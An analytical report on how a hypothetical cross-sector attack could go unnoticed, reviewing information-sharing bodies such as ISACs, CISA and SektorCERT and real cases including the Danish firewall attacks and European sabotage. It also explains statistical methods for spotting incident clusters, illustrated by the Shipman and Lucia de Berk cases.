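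The intruder may also have seen patients' records while changing the stock data. If so, and if the hospital discovered the breach, it would have to report it. If the breach affected fewer than 500 patients, the hospital could report a January attack as late as March of the following year.

The pharmacist could rule out a miscount with a simple check. Suppose the shelf holds 90 boxes and the computer shows 120. Delivery notes show that the pharmacy has received 400 boxes since the shelf was last empty, and dispensing records show that it has issued 310. That leaves 90, so no boxes are missing and the computer's figure is wrong. A software fault or an intruder could have caused the error. The pharmacist could then ask someone who can read the system's log which account changed the number.

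## Organisations that compare incidents across sectors

The pharmacist, the airline supervisor and the utility's IT manager have each seen one part of the hypothetical attack, and none of them has a reason to call the others. Several organisations could connect the three incidents, but most of them put more effort into sharing indicators than into comparing incidents. Sharing indicators can protect the next victim without revealing that two victims have the same attacker.

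### Passing on indicators and comparing incidents

If the water utility reports the network address that the thief used and CISA sends it to the airline, the airline's firewall can block it. But unless the airline reports the blocked attempt, nobody learns that the same address has turned up in two sectors. The STIX format has an entry for such "sightings", though recipients don't have to send one. To compare the incidents themselves, an analyst needs both victims' reports, with dates and circumstances, and time to ask questions.

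| Organisation | What it receives | Who analyses it | What it sends out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector ISACs | Members' indicators and accounts of incidents, and government alerts | ISAC staff and members' security teams | Alerts to members, often without the victim's name |
| National Council of ISACs | Reports and questions from its member ISACs | Staff of the ISACs | Reports and regular calls among the ISACs |
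| CISA | Incident reports, indicators and malware samples | CISA's analysts, sometimes with technology companies | Automated indicators, public advisories and private warnings |
| US fusion centres | Reports of suspicious activity from police, other agencies and companies | State and local analysts, with some federal staff | Reports to local police and federal agencies |
| EU Hybrid Fusion Cell | Intelligence that member states choose to share, and open sources | A team in the EU's intelligence centre | Assessments for governments and EU institutions |
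| EU-CyCLONe, the EU's cyber crisis network | National authorities' accounts of large cyber incidents | National crisis officials, supported by ENISA | A shared picture of the crisis and advice for political leaders |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Reports from victims and regulators, and secret intelligence | NCSC staff, who belong to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ | Advisories, private warnings and direct help |

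ISACs compare incidents well within a sector because their members use similar systems and trust one another with embarrassing details. For comparisons between sectors, the ISACs have a national council, whose members' operations centres hold daily and weekly calls. These calls are useful for asking whether anyone else is seeing the same problem, but in the invented case nobody would ask, because no victim suspects an attack.

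CISA receives reports from every sector and can compare them, but its automatic systems mostly distribute information. CISA (2024) describes sharing the indicators it receives with certain federal agencies in real time. Its staff and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group in which CISA plans and exchanges findings with other agencies and large technology companies, do the slower analytical work.

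The EU splits the work among more bodies. The Hybrid Fusion Cell looks for campaigns that mix cyberattacks with sabotage or disinformation, but it collects no intelligence or technical data of its own and depends on what governments send. EU-CyCLONe coordinates the response after a crisis has been recognised. Under NIS2, national authorities must tell other affected countries about a significant cross-border incident. Otherwise, they send ENISA a summary with anonymised totals every three months, and an analyst could not find a ten-day attack in it.

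The NCSC may be the best placed of these organisations to link incidents across sectors, because it can compare victims' reports with what GCHQ learns by intercepting attackers' communications. It handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 of them as nationally significant. Because it picks its cases by severity, it is unlikely to spend much time on minor incidents, such as an error in a pharmacy's stock count.

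### The decline of CISA's automated indicator sharing

Auditors have measured CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) more closely than any other such service. Participants' computers send indicators to CISA, which distributes them in a form that other participants' computers can read and act on. CISA keeps one collection for federal agencies, a public one for all participants, and a third for organisations that sign a further agreement. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviews the service every two years.

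| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

These figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The 2022 collapse happened largely because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's coverage of the previous review. The inspector general also blamed CISA for having no plan to recruit and keep participants.

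The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89 per cent of the entries in the public collection and 83 per cent of those in the federal one, more than 4 million in each. Without them, the 2024 total would be at most about 2.3 million, compared with 1.1 million in 2023. Most of the company's indicators may also have been counted twice, once in each collection.

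The service reaches more organisations than those that participate directly, because some participants are ISACs that can pass indicators on to their own members. But if one company supplies nearly everything in the feed, the feed mainly shows what that company's customers have experienced. If an analyst finds no overlap between water and aviation, the reason may be that few utilities and airlines contribute.

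The number of indicators shared also doesn't measure their quality. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress on the quality of the information even while the numbers were rising. Participants interviewed for the 2025 review called the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 whom the inspector general approached gave any feedback, and satisfied participants were probably more likely to respond. None of these measures counts incidents that were linked with the help of AIS. The design also makes linking harder, because CISA cannot reveal a private contributor's identity to other federal agencies without the contributor's consent. An agency that receives two matching indicators may therefore not know that they came from an airline and a bank.

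AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. That seems reasonable for blocking known threats quickly, but there is little evidence that AIS helps people discover that scattered incidents are connected.

### Fusion centres and the 2012 Senate review

Fusion centres are state and local offices where police and other agencies pool information. The federal government paid for many of them after reviews of the September 2001 attacks found that agencies had not shared what they knew. *Statement for the Record* (Brooks, 2011) counted 72. In theory, they are better placed than a cyber agency to detect the invented attack, because an analyst there can read about a stolen login, a tampered aircraft record and missing drugs in the same morning.

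In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published the harshest assessment of the centres so far. Its investigators read 610 reports that the centres had drafted for the Department of Homeland Security over about a year, nearly a third of which the department had never published. Some of the reports concerned lawful activity, such as a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, according to Security Magazine. The investigators found no report that had made a "clear and unique" contribution to stopping a terrorist plot, according to The Washington Times (2012). The department could not say how much it had spent, and its estimates ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion.

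The department called the review out of date, because the reports it examined were two to three years old, and accused the investigators of refusing to look at relevant data, according to FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers* (2012). Others objected to the standard used to judge the centres. In Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel's criticisms* (2012), one defender compares the centres to an interstate highway, which the government builds for long journeys knowing that local people will also use it for short ones. He also points to about 25,000 vetted reports of suspicious activity that the centres had helped produce in a year. The subcommittee's parent committee also disowned the review and credited the centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". Dansky (2012), in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, sided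 with the subcommittee on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a long-standing critic of the centres.

The defenders have a point that a centre that mostly helps with local crime will look bad if it is judged only by foiled terrorist plots. But the number of vetted reports, 25,000, doesn't show how often an analyst used two of them to link incidents that would otherwise have stayed unconnected, which was the centres' purpose.

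A centre can also link events that are unrelated, as one case in the review shows. In November 2011 a pump failed at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. A technician checked the control system's log and found that somebody had connected from Russia five months earlier, using a contractor's login. The state's fusion centre linked the connection to the pump failure and reported that hackers had stolen the login and wrecked the pump. In fact, the contractor had connected while on holiday in Russia because the utility had asked him to look at some data, and the pump had broken down on its own. A phone call to the contractor, whose username was in the log, would have settled the matter.

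The department's intelligence office had meanwhile sent the story to Congress and the intelligence agencies. It later defended the report as a success because the report had generated "interest", according to the ACLU's *DHS Issued False 'Water Pump Hack' Report; Called It a 'Success'*. The false link came from a contractor's login at a water utility, the same kind of clue that would be most valuable in the invented case.

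### Denmark, May 2023

SektorCERT, a non-profit funded by Danish infrastructure companies, uses sensors on its members' internet connections to monitor the traffic of about 300 companies. Because the traffic is monitored in one place, an analyst can notice a pattern before any member has reported anything.

On 25 April 2023 the manufacturer Zyxel announced a serious flaw in firewalls that many SektorCERT members used. An attacker could take over an unpatched firewall by sending it a single packet, without a password. SektorCERT urged its members on 1 May to install the patch. On 11 May attackers sent such a packet to 16 Danish energy companies at the same time and gained control of 11 firewalls, which then sent back their settings and usernames. SektorCERT's staff worked with the companies and their suppliers through the night and secured all 11.

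A second wave began on 22 May. Attackers loaded malicious software onto more firewalls and used some of them to attack targets abroad. Some companies disconnected from the internet to contain the damage. Then a single 1,340-byte packet set off an alarm. It had been sent to an address that SektorCERT associated with Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence that had twice caused power cuts in Ukraine. By 30 May attackers had got into 22 companies. Industrial Cyber's *SektorCERT reports cyber attack against Danish critical infrastructure* quotes at length from the account that SektorCERT published that November. SektorCERT called the attack the most extensive on Danish infrastructure to date and said a state might have been involved, but that it could neither confirm nor rule out Sandworm's involvement.

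*Clearing the Fog of War* (2024), from the security company Forescout, argues that the two waves were unrelated. Working attack code for the Zyxel flaw became public on 19 May, and somebody scanned the whole internet for vulnerable firewalls the next day. Between 24 and 26 May, Forescout's decoy devices recorded 12 attacks that resembled those in Denmark and fetched files from the same servers. Similar attacks continued until October. The addresses attributed to Sandworm had also served a criminal botnet, a network of hijacked devices, and one of them probably belonged to a hacked storage drive. On this evidence, the second wave was a criminal campaign against anyone with an unpatched Zyxel firewall, including some Danish energy companies.

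Forescout's case on the second wave is convincing, mainly because it has data from outside Denmark. SektorCERT could see only its members, so a worldwide campaign looked to it like an attack on them. Any organisation that watches a single sector or country runs the same risk. The error matters because a utility elsewhere in Europe might read that Russia was attacking Denmark and put off updating its own firewalls.

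The first wave looks much more like the work of one actor. It came before attack code was public, so someone had to write their own. The captured firewalls also connected to the same server and received the same command. Forescout accepts that these attackers may have chosen energy companies deliberately, though it found no direct link to Sandworm.

SektorCERT was also struck that the attackers "did not miss a single shot". All 16 firewalls they targeted were vulnerable, although no public list of vulnerable devices existed. The fewer members had installed the patch, the less surprising this is. An attacker who picked 16 Zyxel firewalls at random would find all of them vulnerable about once in 65,000 tries if half of the Zyxel firewalls were still vulnerable, but nearly one time in five if nine in ten were. Forescout suggests that the attackers could have listed likely Zyxel firewalls and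 assumed they were unpatched.

SektorCERT found that sharing indicators fails when attackers hit all their targets at once, because the first victim has no time to warn the second. Such an attack took unusual planning in 2023. AI agents working in parallel make it much easier, and then only central monitoring like SektorCERT's would help while the attack is under way.

Denmark's 16 targets were easy to compare, however, because they were in one sector, used the same firewall and received the same packet on the same day. A case in Poland was closer to the invented one. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck renewable energy plants, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* treats these attacks as coordinated. A body that watched only the energy sector would not have had the manufacturer in its data.

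### Arson, parcels and cables in Europe

European police and intelligence services have faced a similar problem outside computer networks. Since 2024 they have linked fires and other sabotage in several countries to Russia. The attackers are often young, short of money and recruited through messaging apps such as Telegram. They may not know one another or who is paying them, so police who arrest one of them may think they have solved a local crime.

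The parcel fires of July 2024 left the clearest evidence of coordination. A parcel caught fire at Leipzig airport on 20 July, shortly before it was due to go on a cargo plane. Another burned in a delivery lorry in Poland on 21 July, and a third in a Birmingham warehouse on 22 July. A fourth failed to ignite. Police in each country saw only one fire at a parcel company, and overheated batteries do sometimes set parcels alight. But tracking records showed that all four parcels had been posted in Vilnius on 19 July. The devices also matched, with timers and incendiary material hidden in massage cushions and cosmetics tubes. In September 2025 Lithuanian prosecutors named 15 suspects and said that people connected to Russian military intelligence had organised the operation.

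Investigators linked two other fires through the people involved. An IKEA shop in Vilnius burned on 9 May 2024, and a Warsaw shopping centre with about 1,400 small businesses burned three days later. Lithuanian prosecutors say two Ukrainian teenagers agreed at a meeting in Warsaw to start the Vilnius fire for €10,000 and a BMW. A Lithuanian court convicted one of them in November 2025. The Polish government blames Russian intelligence for both fires. The proof is probably firmest in a London case, where a man admitted organising an arson attack on a warehouse with supplies for Ukraine. His phone contained his messages with an account connected to the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

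The evidence about damaged cables in the Baltic Sea is much weaker. Two cables broke within two days in November 2024, and a Chinese ship had passed over both. Germany's defence minister said nobody believed it was an accident, but Swedish investigators later could not establish whether the ship's crew had dropped the anchor on purpose. When a cable between Latvia and Sweden broke in January 2025, Swedish prosecutors seized a ship, then concluded that bad weather, poor equipment and poor seamanship were to blame. Finland prosecuted three officers of a tanker that had dragged its anchor across five cables on Christmas Day 2024, but a Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on intent.

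Cable breaks are also much more common than burning parcels from one city. Cables break 150 to 200 times a year worldwide, mostly because of fishing gear and anchors. Several breaks in a small, shallow sea within 15 months are still suspicious. Russia denies involvement in both the arson and the cable breaks. The proven arson cases make Russian sabotage of cables more plausible, since a state that pays for arson might well pay for a dragged anchor, but they are not evidence of what happened on a particular ship. If officials count every new break as an attack, they risk making a series of false links, each of which makes the next look better founded.

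Police connected the parcels and the arson cases through physical evidence, seized phones, payments and suspects who talked. They could gather this evidence because the crimes were serious enough to investigate for months and there were people to arrest. AI agents would leave no recruits to arrest, and eight small incidents would not justify an investigation on that scale.

### American cooperation at the end of 2026

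Companies in the United States share threat information under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims over what they share, and exempts the information from public disclosure. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It has lapsed twice, for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and for a few days early in 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

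Hardly anyone in the debate opposes the information sharing law itself. Starks (2026) explains in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years and the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long extension to include limits on CISA, which he says has threatened free speech. The administration and 35 business groups want a simple extension. The business groups argue that defenders can share information quickly only if they are sure of their legal position.

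The effect of a lapse in the law is unclear. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, has seen little change in sharing, Bureaucracy Times reports. But his members are security companies that have committed to sharing, and a hospital's lawyers may be more cautious. Companies can still share without the law, at their own legal risk. The reports most likely to be lost are those where a manager is unsure whether an oddity is worth mentioning, and these matter most for linking small incidents.

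CISA is rebuilding after heavy staff losses in 2025. In September 2026 it was preparing to hire roughly 250 people (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). New analysts will need time to learn what normal looks like in sectors new to them. The states' ISAC, which helped connect problems in seven states during the first Cyber Storm exercise, lost its federal funding in September 2025 and now depends on members' fees. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) describes a trial of AI to help state and local governments find and rank their weaknesses. Many of these governments have fewer than five security staff. The federal government has also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which used to investigate major incidents.

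Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes ANCHOR-CI, CISA's new structure for talking to industry, as a way to expand information sharing and coordination. It fills a gap left in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security closed the council under which companies and officials could meet in private. A forum like this builds the trust that makes people willing to contact each other, but it does not by itself make anyone responsible for comparing incident reports.

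### A sharing centre for AI

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI-related threats across critical sectors. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an industry alliance including Nvidia plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports on a proposal to give AI the same official status as energy or banking, with CISA as its lead agency.

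The US government's coordination efforts so far mostly concern vulnerabilities. A group announced in July 2026 lets AI developers and operators of essential services share the software flaws that AI finds, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This may prevent attacks, but a list of flaws does not show who has exploited them or where.

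One of the three subcommittees of the president's AI task force deals with incident reporting and response. On 12 November, its members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). CISA, which is about to receive most incident reports, is not a member of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

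A centre that collects reports of AI-powered attacks also depends on victims knowing that AI was involved. In the invented case, the utility would not send its phishing email to an AI-ISAC, and the pharmacist would not send her stock count. The centre would learn of the attack only if it also received ordinary incident reports from the other sectors, or if an AI developer noticed what its own system was doing.

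## Statistical tests for clusters of incidents

An office that received every incident report from every sector would constantly find clusters and have to decide which ones to investigate. Statistical tests can help by estimating how often chance alone would produce a given cluster, but they can't identify its cause. The tests also depend on how often incidents normally happen and how often they happen together for an innocent reason, and nobody has measured either rate well across sectors.

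The sector examples below use invented numbers. The cases of a British doctor and a Dutch nurse are real and show what happens when people apply such tests to individuals.

### Choosing the pattern after the event

If water, aviation, banking and health each have a serious outage every 30 days on average, at random and independently of one another, then each has about a 21 per cent chance of at least one outage in a given week. The chance that all four have one in the same week is 0.208 to the fourth power, or about 0.0019. That would happen about once in 530 weeks, or roughly ten years.

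Suppose an analyst notices that these four sectors have all had outages this week. These particular four would all have outages in the same week only about once a decade, but she would have been just as struck by energy, rail, food and telecommunications, or by any of the 1,820 possible sets of four. At least four of the 16 sectors have an outage in 43 per cent of weeks, so she can expect a coincidence this striking nearly every other week.

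Both calculations are correct, but the small number applies only if she named the four sectors before the week began. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a Royal Statistical Society report by Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), gives a similar example with dates. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance of eight or more on a particular day is below 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one day has eight or more is over 93 per cent.

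People who study a cluster after the fact, such as the technology outages of November 2026, choose the length of the period, the kinds of incident and how large an outage must be to count. Each choice makes it more likely that they will find a striking cluster that arose by chance. The standard remedy is to treat the first cluster as a hypothesis, write down exactly what would confirm it, and test that on later data, but a ten-day attack may leave no later data to test.

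### Counting incidents with the Poisson model

The Poisson model describes how many events to expect in a period if they happen at random at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly k events is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Suppose a country's hospital pharmacies normally report three cases of altered stock records a week, and this week they report eight. Adding the chances of eight, nine, ten and so on gives a 1.2 per cent chance of eight or more cases in a week.

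This figure is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing unusual is going on. Many people misread it as the probability that nothing unusual is going on, which would make an attack 98.8 per cent likely. Green and colleagues compare this mistake to assuming that a four-legged animal is almost certainly a dog because nearly all dogs have four legs.

A p-value of 1.2 per cent is also weaker evidence when analysts run many tests. If they run this test every week for each of 16 sectors, they will get about ten false alarms a year.

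The Poisson model assumes a constant average rate, which is rarely true. Incidents rise when a new software flaw becomes public, and reports fall over Christmas. Statisticians call the extra variation this causes overdispersion. If the weekly rate still averages three but follows an exponential distribution, the chance of eight or more reports in a week rises from 1.2 to 10 per cent.

The model also assumes that incidents don't cause one another or share a cause. Suppose the four sectors above all use the same cloud provider, which fails in one week out of 100 and causes all four to fail. They will then fail together about once in 84 weeks instead of once in 530, and the provider will be the cause about five times out of six. An analyst who doesn't know about the provider would mistake these failures for strong evidence of coordination.

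### Combining weak evidence from several sectors

Sometimes no single sector has a remarkable week, but several have slightly odd ones. Fisher's method, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, combines their p-values into one:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If only chance is at work and the tests are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which gives the combined p-value. For four sectors with p-values of 0.05 each, X is about 24 and the combined p-value is about 0.0023, or one in 430.

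Multiplying the four p-values gives one in 160,000, but this is not a valid combined p-value. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) show why in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*. If a nurse works on 100 wards and has an ordinary record on each, with a p-value of about one half, the product is about one in 10^30, although nothing unusual has happened. Any long list of p-values has a tiny product, so Fisher's method compares the product with what the same number of random p-values would give.

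Dependence between sectors badly undermines this method. If one cloud failure caused all four odd weeks, the analyst has counted one piece of evidence four times, and the correct p-value is 0.05. An alarm set at 0.0023 would go off about 20 times as often as she intended. She must also include every sector she tested, because picking the four lowest p-values out of 16 is another way of choosing the pattern after seeing the data.

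### Searching through places and dates

An analyst who doesn't know where or when an attack began could test every area and every run of days, but thousands of tests would produce many false alarms. A scan statistic avoids this problem by finding the most unusual combination of area and dates, then comparing it with the most unusual combination the same search would typically find by chance.

Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, developed a version for New York's syndromic surveillance that needs only case counts. Applied to incident reports, it would work like this:

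1. Count the reports from each area on each day.
2. Calculate the expected count for each area and day, which is the area's share of all reports multiplied by that day's total. An area with 10 per cent of all reports should have five on a day with 50.
3. Draw a window, meaning a circle on the map and a run of days ending today. If it contains c reports when μ were expected, out of C in total, its score is (c/μ)^c × ((C − c)/(C − μ))^(C − c). With 14 reports when five were expected, out of 1,000, the score is about 230.
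4. Do the same for thousands of overlapping windows and keep the highest score.
5. Shuffle the dates among the reports 999 times, and find the highest score each time. If 30 of the shuffled sets do at least as well as the real data, the p-value is 31 in 1,000, or about 3 per cent.

Kulldorff and colleagues tested their method on a year of past emergency visits for diarrhoea, locating patients by home in one analysis and by hospital in the other. They set the threshold so that chance would produce about one signal a year in each analysis, and got eight signals in all. The strongest was a two-day cluster of 63 patients, where about 35 were expected, just before a citywide rise that laboratories traced mainly to rotavirus. If every signal near a citywide outbreak was real, at most two of the eight were false. That is a good result, though counting every such signal as real is generous. A cruder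 method, which used the count from a week earlier as the expected number, produced at least one "significant" cluster on every day of the year.

Their first attempts also produced strong false signals because some hospitals had failed to send data. This problem would be much worse with incident reports, since most organisations send nothing in most weeks and an analyst can't tell whether they had no incidents or didn't report them.

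The method suits coordinated attacks less well than outbreaks. It corrects for days on which reports rise everywhere, so it would miss an attack that strikes the whole country at once. It also needs a fair number of cases, and Kulldorff and colleagues say it would not detect three cases of anthrax. An attacker's victims may also be far apart. A water utility and an airline might be linked only by something like a shared contractor, so analysts would need to map suppliers instead of locations.

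Shuffling also treats every report as a separate event. If a faulty update causes 12 hospitals in one area to file reports on the same day, shuffling scatters those 12 reports over the month, which makes the real cluster look far rarer than it is.

### A few real signals among thousands of reports

The invented attack affects eight organisations among many thousands, and none of them notices much. Higher criticism is a method meant for problems of this kind. It tests whether a small fraction of a large set of results reflects real effects, without identifying which ones. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976, and Donoho and Jin developed it in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites later uses in fields as different as genetics and cosmology.

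Suppose 1,000 organisations each calculate a p-value for how odd their week was. By chance, about ten of them should get a value below 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. If 25 do, the excess is 4.8 standard deviations, which independent organisations would produce less than once in 10,000 weeks. Higher criticism repeats this comparison at many thresholds and keeps the largest excess:

HC = the largest value of √n × (i/n − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ))

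Here n is the number of organisations and pᵢ is the i-th smallest p-value. Analysts usually leave out the larger half of the p-values.

Counting the organisations with low p-values would reveal eight victims only if each had a very unusual week. Among 10,000 organisations, about 100 will have a p-value below 0.01 by chance, and eight more would be an excess of only 0.8 standard deviations. But if each victim had a week that should happen only once in 10,000, an analyst would expect to find nine such weeks instead of one. A wrong stock figure at a pharmacy is too common to make a week that unusual.

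Shared suppliers weaken this test too. Suppose the 1,000 organisations fall into 50 groups of 20, and the members of each group use the same software and have their odd weeks at the same time. The standard deviation of the count then rises from 3.1 to about 14, so an excess of 15, which looked like overwhelming evidence before, is barely more than one standard deviation.

### How often an alarm would be right

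Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of the clusters caused by a single attacker and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of the others. How far an analyst can trust an alarm still depends on the base rate, which is the share of all tested clusters that are caused by a single attacker.

If one cluster in 1,000 comes from a single attacker, then 100,000 clusters include 100 such cases, and the test detects 90 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms among the other 99,900. So only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are correct. Green and colleagues use the same figures for a medical test, where a patient who tests positive for a rare disease has only about one chance in 12 of having it.

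Bayes' rule gives the result more quickly:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The test gives an alarm 90 per cent of the time when there is an attacker and 1 per cent of the time when there isn't. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or 90. The odds of an attacker are 1 to 999 before the alarm, and multiplying them by 90 gives the odds after it, 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11.

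| Share of clusters with a single attacker | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. An analyst can make each alarm more likely to be right by using a test that gives fewer false alarms. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the false alarm rate must be below 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be right. The analyst can also look for a different kind of evidence, such as the same login appearing at two victims.

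An alarm that is right 8 per cent of the time can still be useful. An office that examined 1,000 clusters a year would get about 11 alarms, ten of them false. Checking all 11 by phone would take a modest amount of work and might well be worthwhile to find one attack. But too many of the alarms would be false to justify issuing a public warning or blaming a foreign government each time.

### Harold Shipman: how early, and at what cost

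Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who killed his patients, mostly with injections of diamorphine. Police arrested him in 1998 and a jury convicted him of 15 murders in 2000. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a public inquiry later identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. The inquiry also examined whether death statistics could have exposed him sooner.

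Statisticians answered this with a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which grew out of quality control in wartime arms factories. In a simple version for detecting a doubled death rate, the analyst multiplies each year's deaths by 0.69, subtracts the expected number and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. Suppose a doctor should have ten deaths a year. In a normal year the total falls by about three, or stays at zero. In a year with 18 deaths it rises by about 2.5. If the alarm is set at 3, two such years in a row will trigger it, although neither would do so alone.

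With the right data, such a chart could have raised an alarm about Shipman as early as the end of 1985, about 13 years before his arrest. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, found that the date could be as late as 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors used for comparison. A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital, puts the alarm about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. But nobody was collecting death rates for individual doctors at the time.

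For the Shipman inquiry, a team at Imperial College London applied the method to 1,009 family doctors for the years 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' age, so the team allowed for overdispersion. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold, and investigators found no evidence of wrongdoing by the other 11. The team's *Lancet* paper, *Following Shipman* (2003), also reports that 33 doctors crossed a lower threshold and that Shipman was not the most extreme of them.

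One of the 12 alarms identified a murderer, which is close to the 8 per cent in the calculation above. That rate makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers knew that their sample contained a murderer. If the same proportion of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales had crossed the higher threshold, the chart would have flagged about 290 innocent doctors.

Clearing those doctors takes a lot of work. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) looked into five of the 11, all in West Sussex. Their patients' death rates were between 1.45 and 2.39 times the local average, after adjusting for age and sex. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 dead patients. In 39 cases, neither reviewer was sure that they would have signed the death certificate. These cases looked worrying until the investigators realised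 that the notes were incomplete.

The most likely explanation was that the five doctors looked after many nursing home residents, who have a high death rate. More than a third of their patients' deaths occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally. But the patient register did not record who lived in a nursing home, so Billett and colleagues could not calculate the expected death rate among those residents. They called the investigation time-consuming and costly, and it covered only one year for each doctor.

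Cyber analysts would probably face the same difficulties. A hospital might file an unusual number of incident reports because its security team is conscientious, and an incomplete log can look as if an intruder erased part of it. Analysts can easily dismiss a false alarm only if somebody has already recorded the innocent explanation.

English regulators have nevertheless made good use of such alarms. Since 2007, a system at Imperial College has sent hospitals monthly alerts about high death rates in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes the system as critical in triggering the investigation that exposed severe failings at Stafford Hospital. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, 2011) describes monitoring more than 200,000 mortality indicators at once. At that scale,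 a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce 200 false alarms each time, so a regulator needs strict thresholds and someone to assess each alert before it acts.

### Lucia de Berk: a false link

In December 2001 Dutch police arrested Lucia de Berk, a nurse at a children's hospital in The Hague. After a child in her care died suddenly, hospital officials had reviewed earlier deaths and resuscitations on her shifts. She had worked 201 of 1,734 shifts across three wards in two hospitals, and 14 of the 27 recorded incidents had happened during her shifts. If incidents were spread evenly over all shifts, about three would have happened during hers.

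Henk Elffers, a law psychologist whom the court consulted on the statistics, calculated the chance of this at one in 342 million. He assumed that every shift on a ward carried the same risk and that incidents were independent. Under those assumptions, a nurse's shifts are like balls drawn from a bag that holds one ball for each shift on the ward, with red balls for the shifts that had incidents. The calculation gives the chance that a nurse draws so many red balls.

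Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, recalculated it from the same data:

| Method | Chance of 14 or more incidents |
|---|---|
| Elffers: a p-value for each ward, multiplied together | 1 in 342 million |
| All three wards combined, with the same risk for every nurse | 1 in 3.8 million |
| All three wards combined, with a risk that varies between nurses | 1 in 49 |

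Elffers had multiplied p-values, an error that Fisher's method avoids. Multiplying them makes a nurse look more suspicious with each change of hospital. The last row allows for overdispersion, or extra variation between nurses. Some call a doctor sooner than others, which turns an event into a recorded incident, and some work more of the shifts on which patients tend to deteriorate. Gill and colleagues chose an exponential distribution for this variation without data on real nurses, so one in 49 is only an illustration. It does show that the huge figure depended on an unchecked assumption.

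Elffers also knew that the children's ward had drawn attention because of its cluster, so he multiplied that ward's p-value by 27, the number of nurses who worked there. Meester and colleagues object that this choice was arbitrary, since he could equally have counted all the nurses in the hospital or in the Netherlands. The four sectors pose the same problem, which has no uniquely correct answer once people have seen the data.

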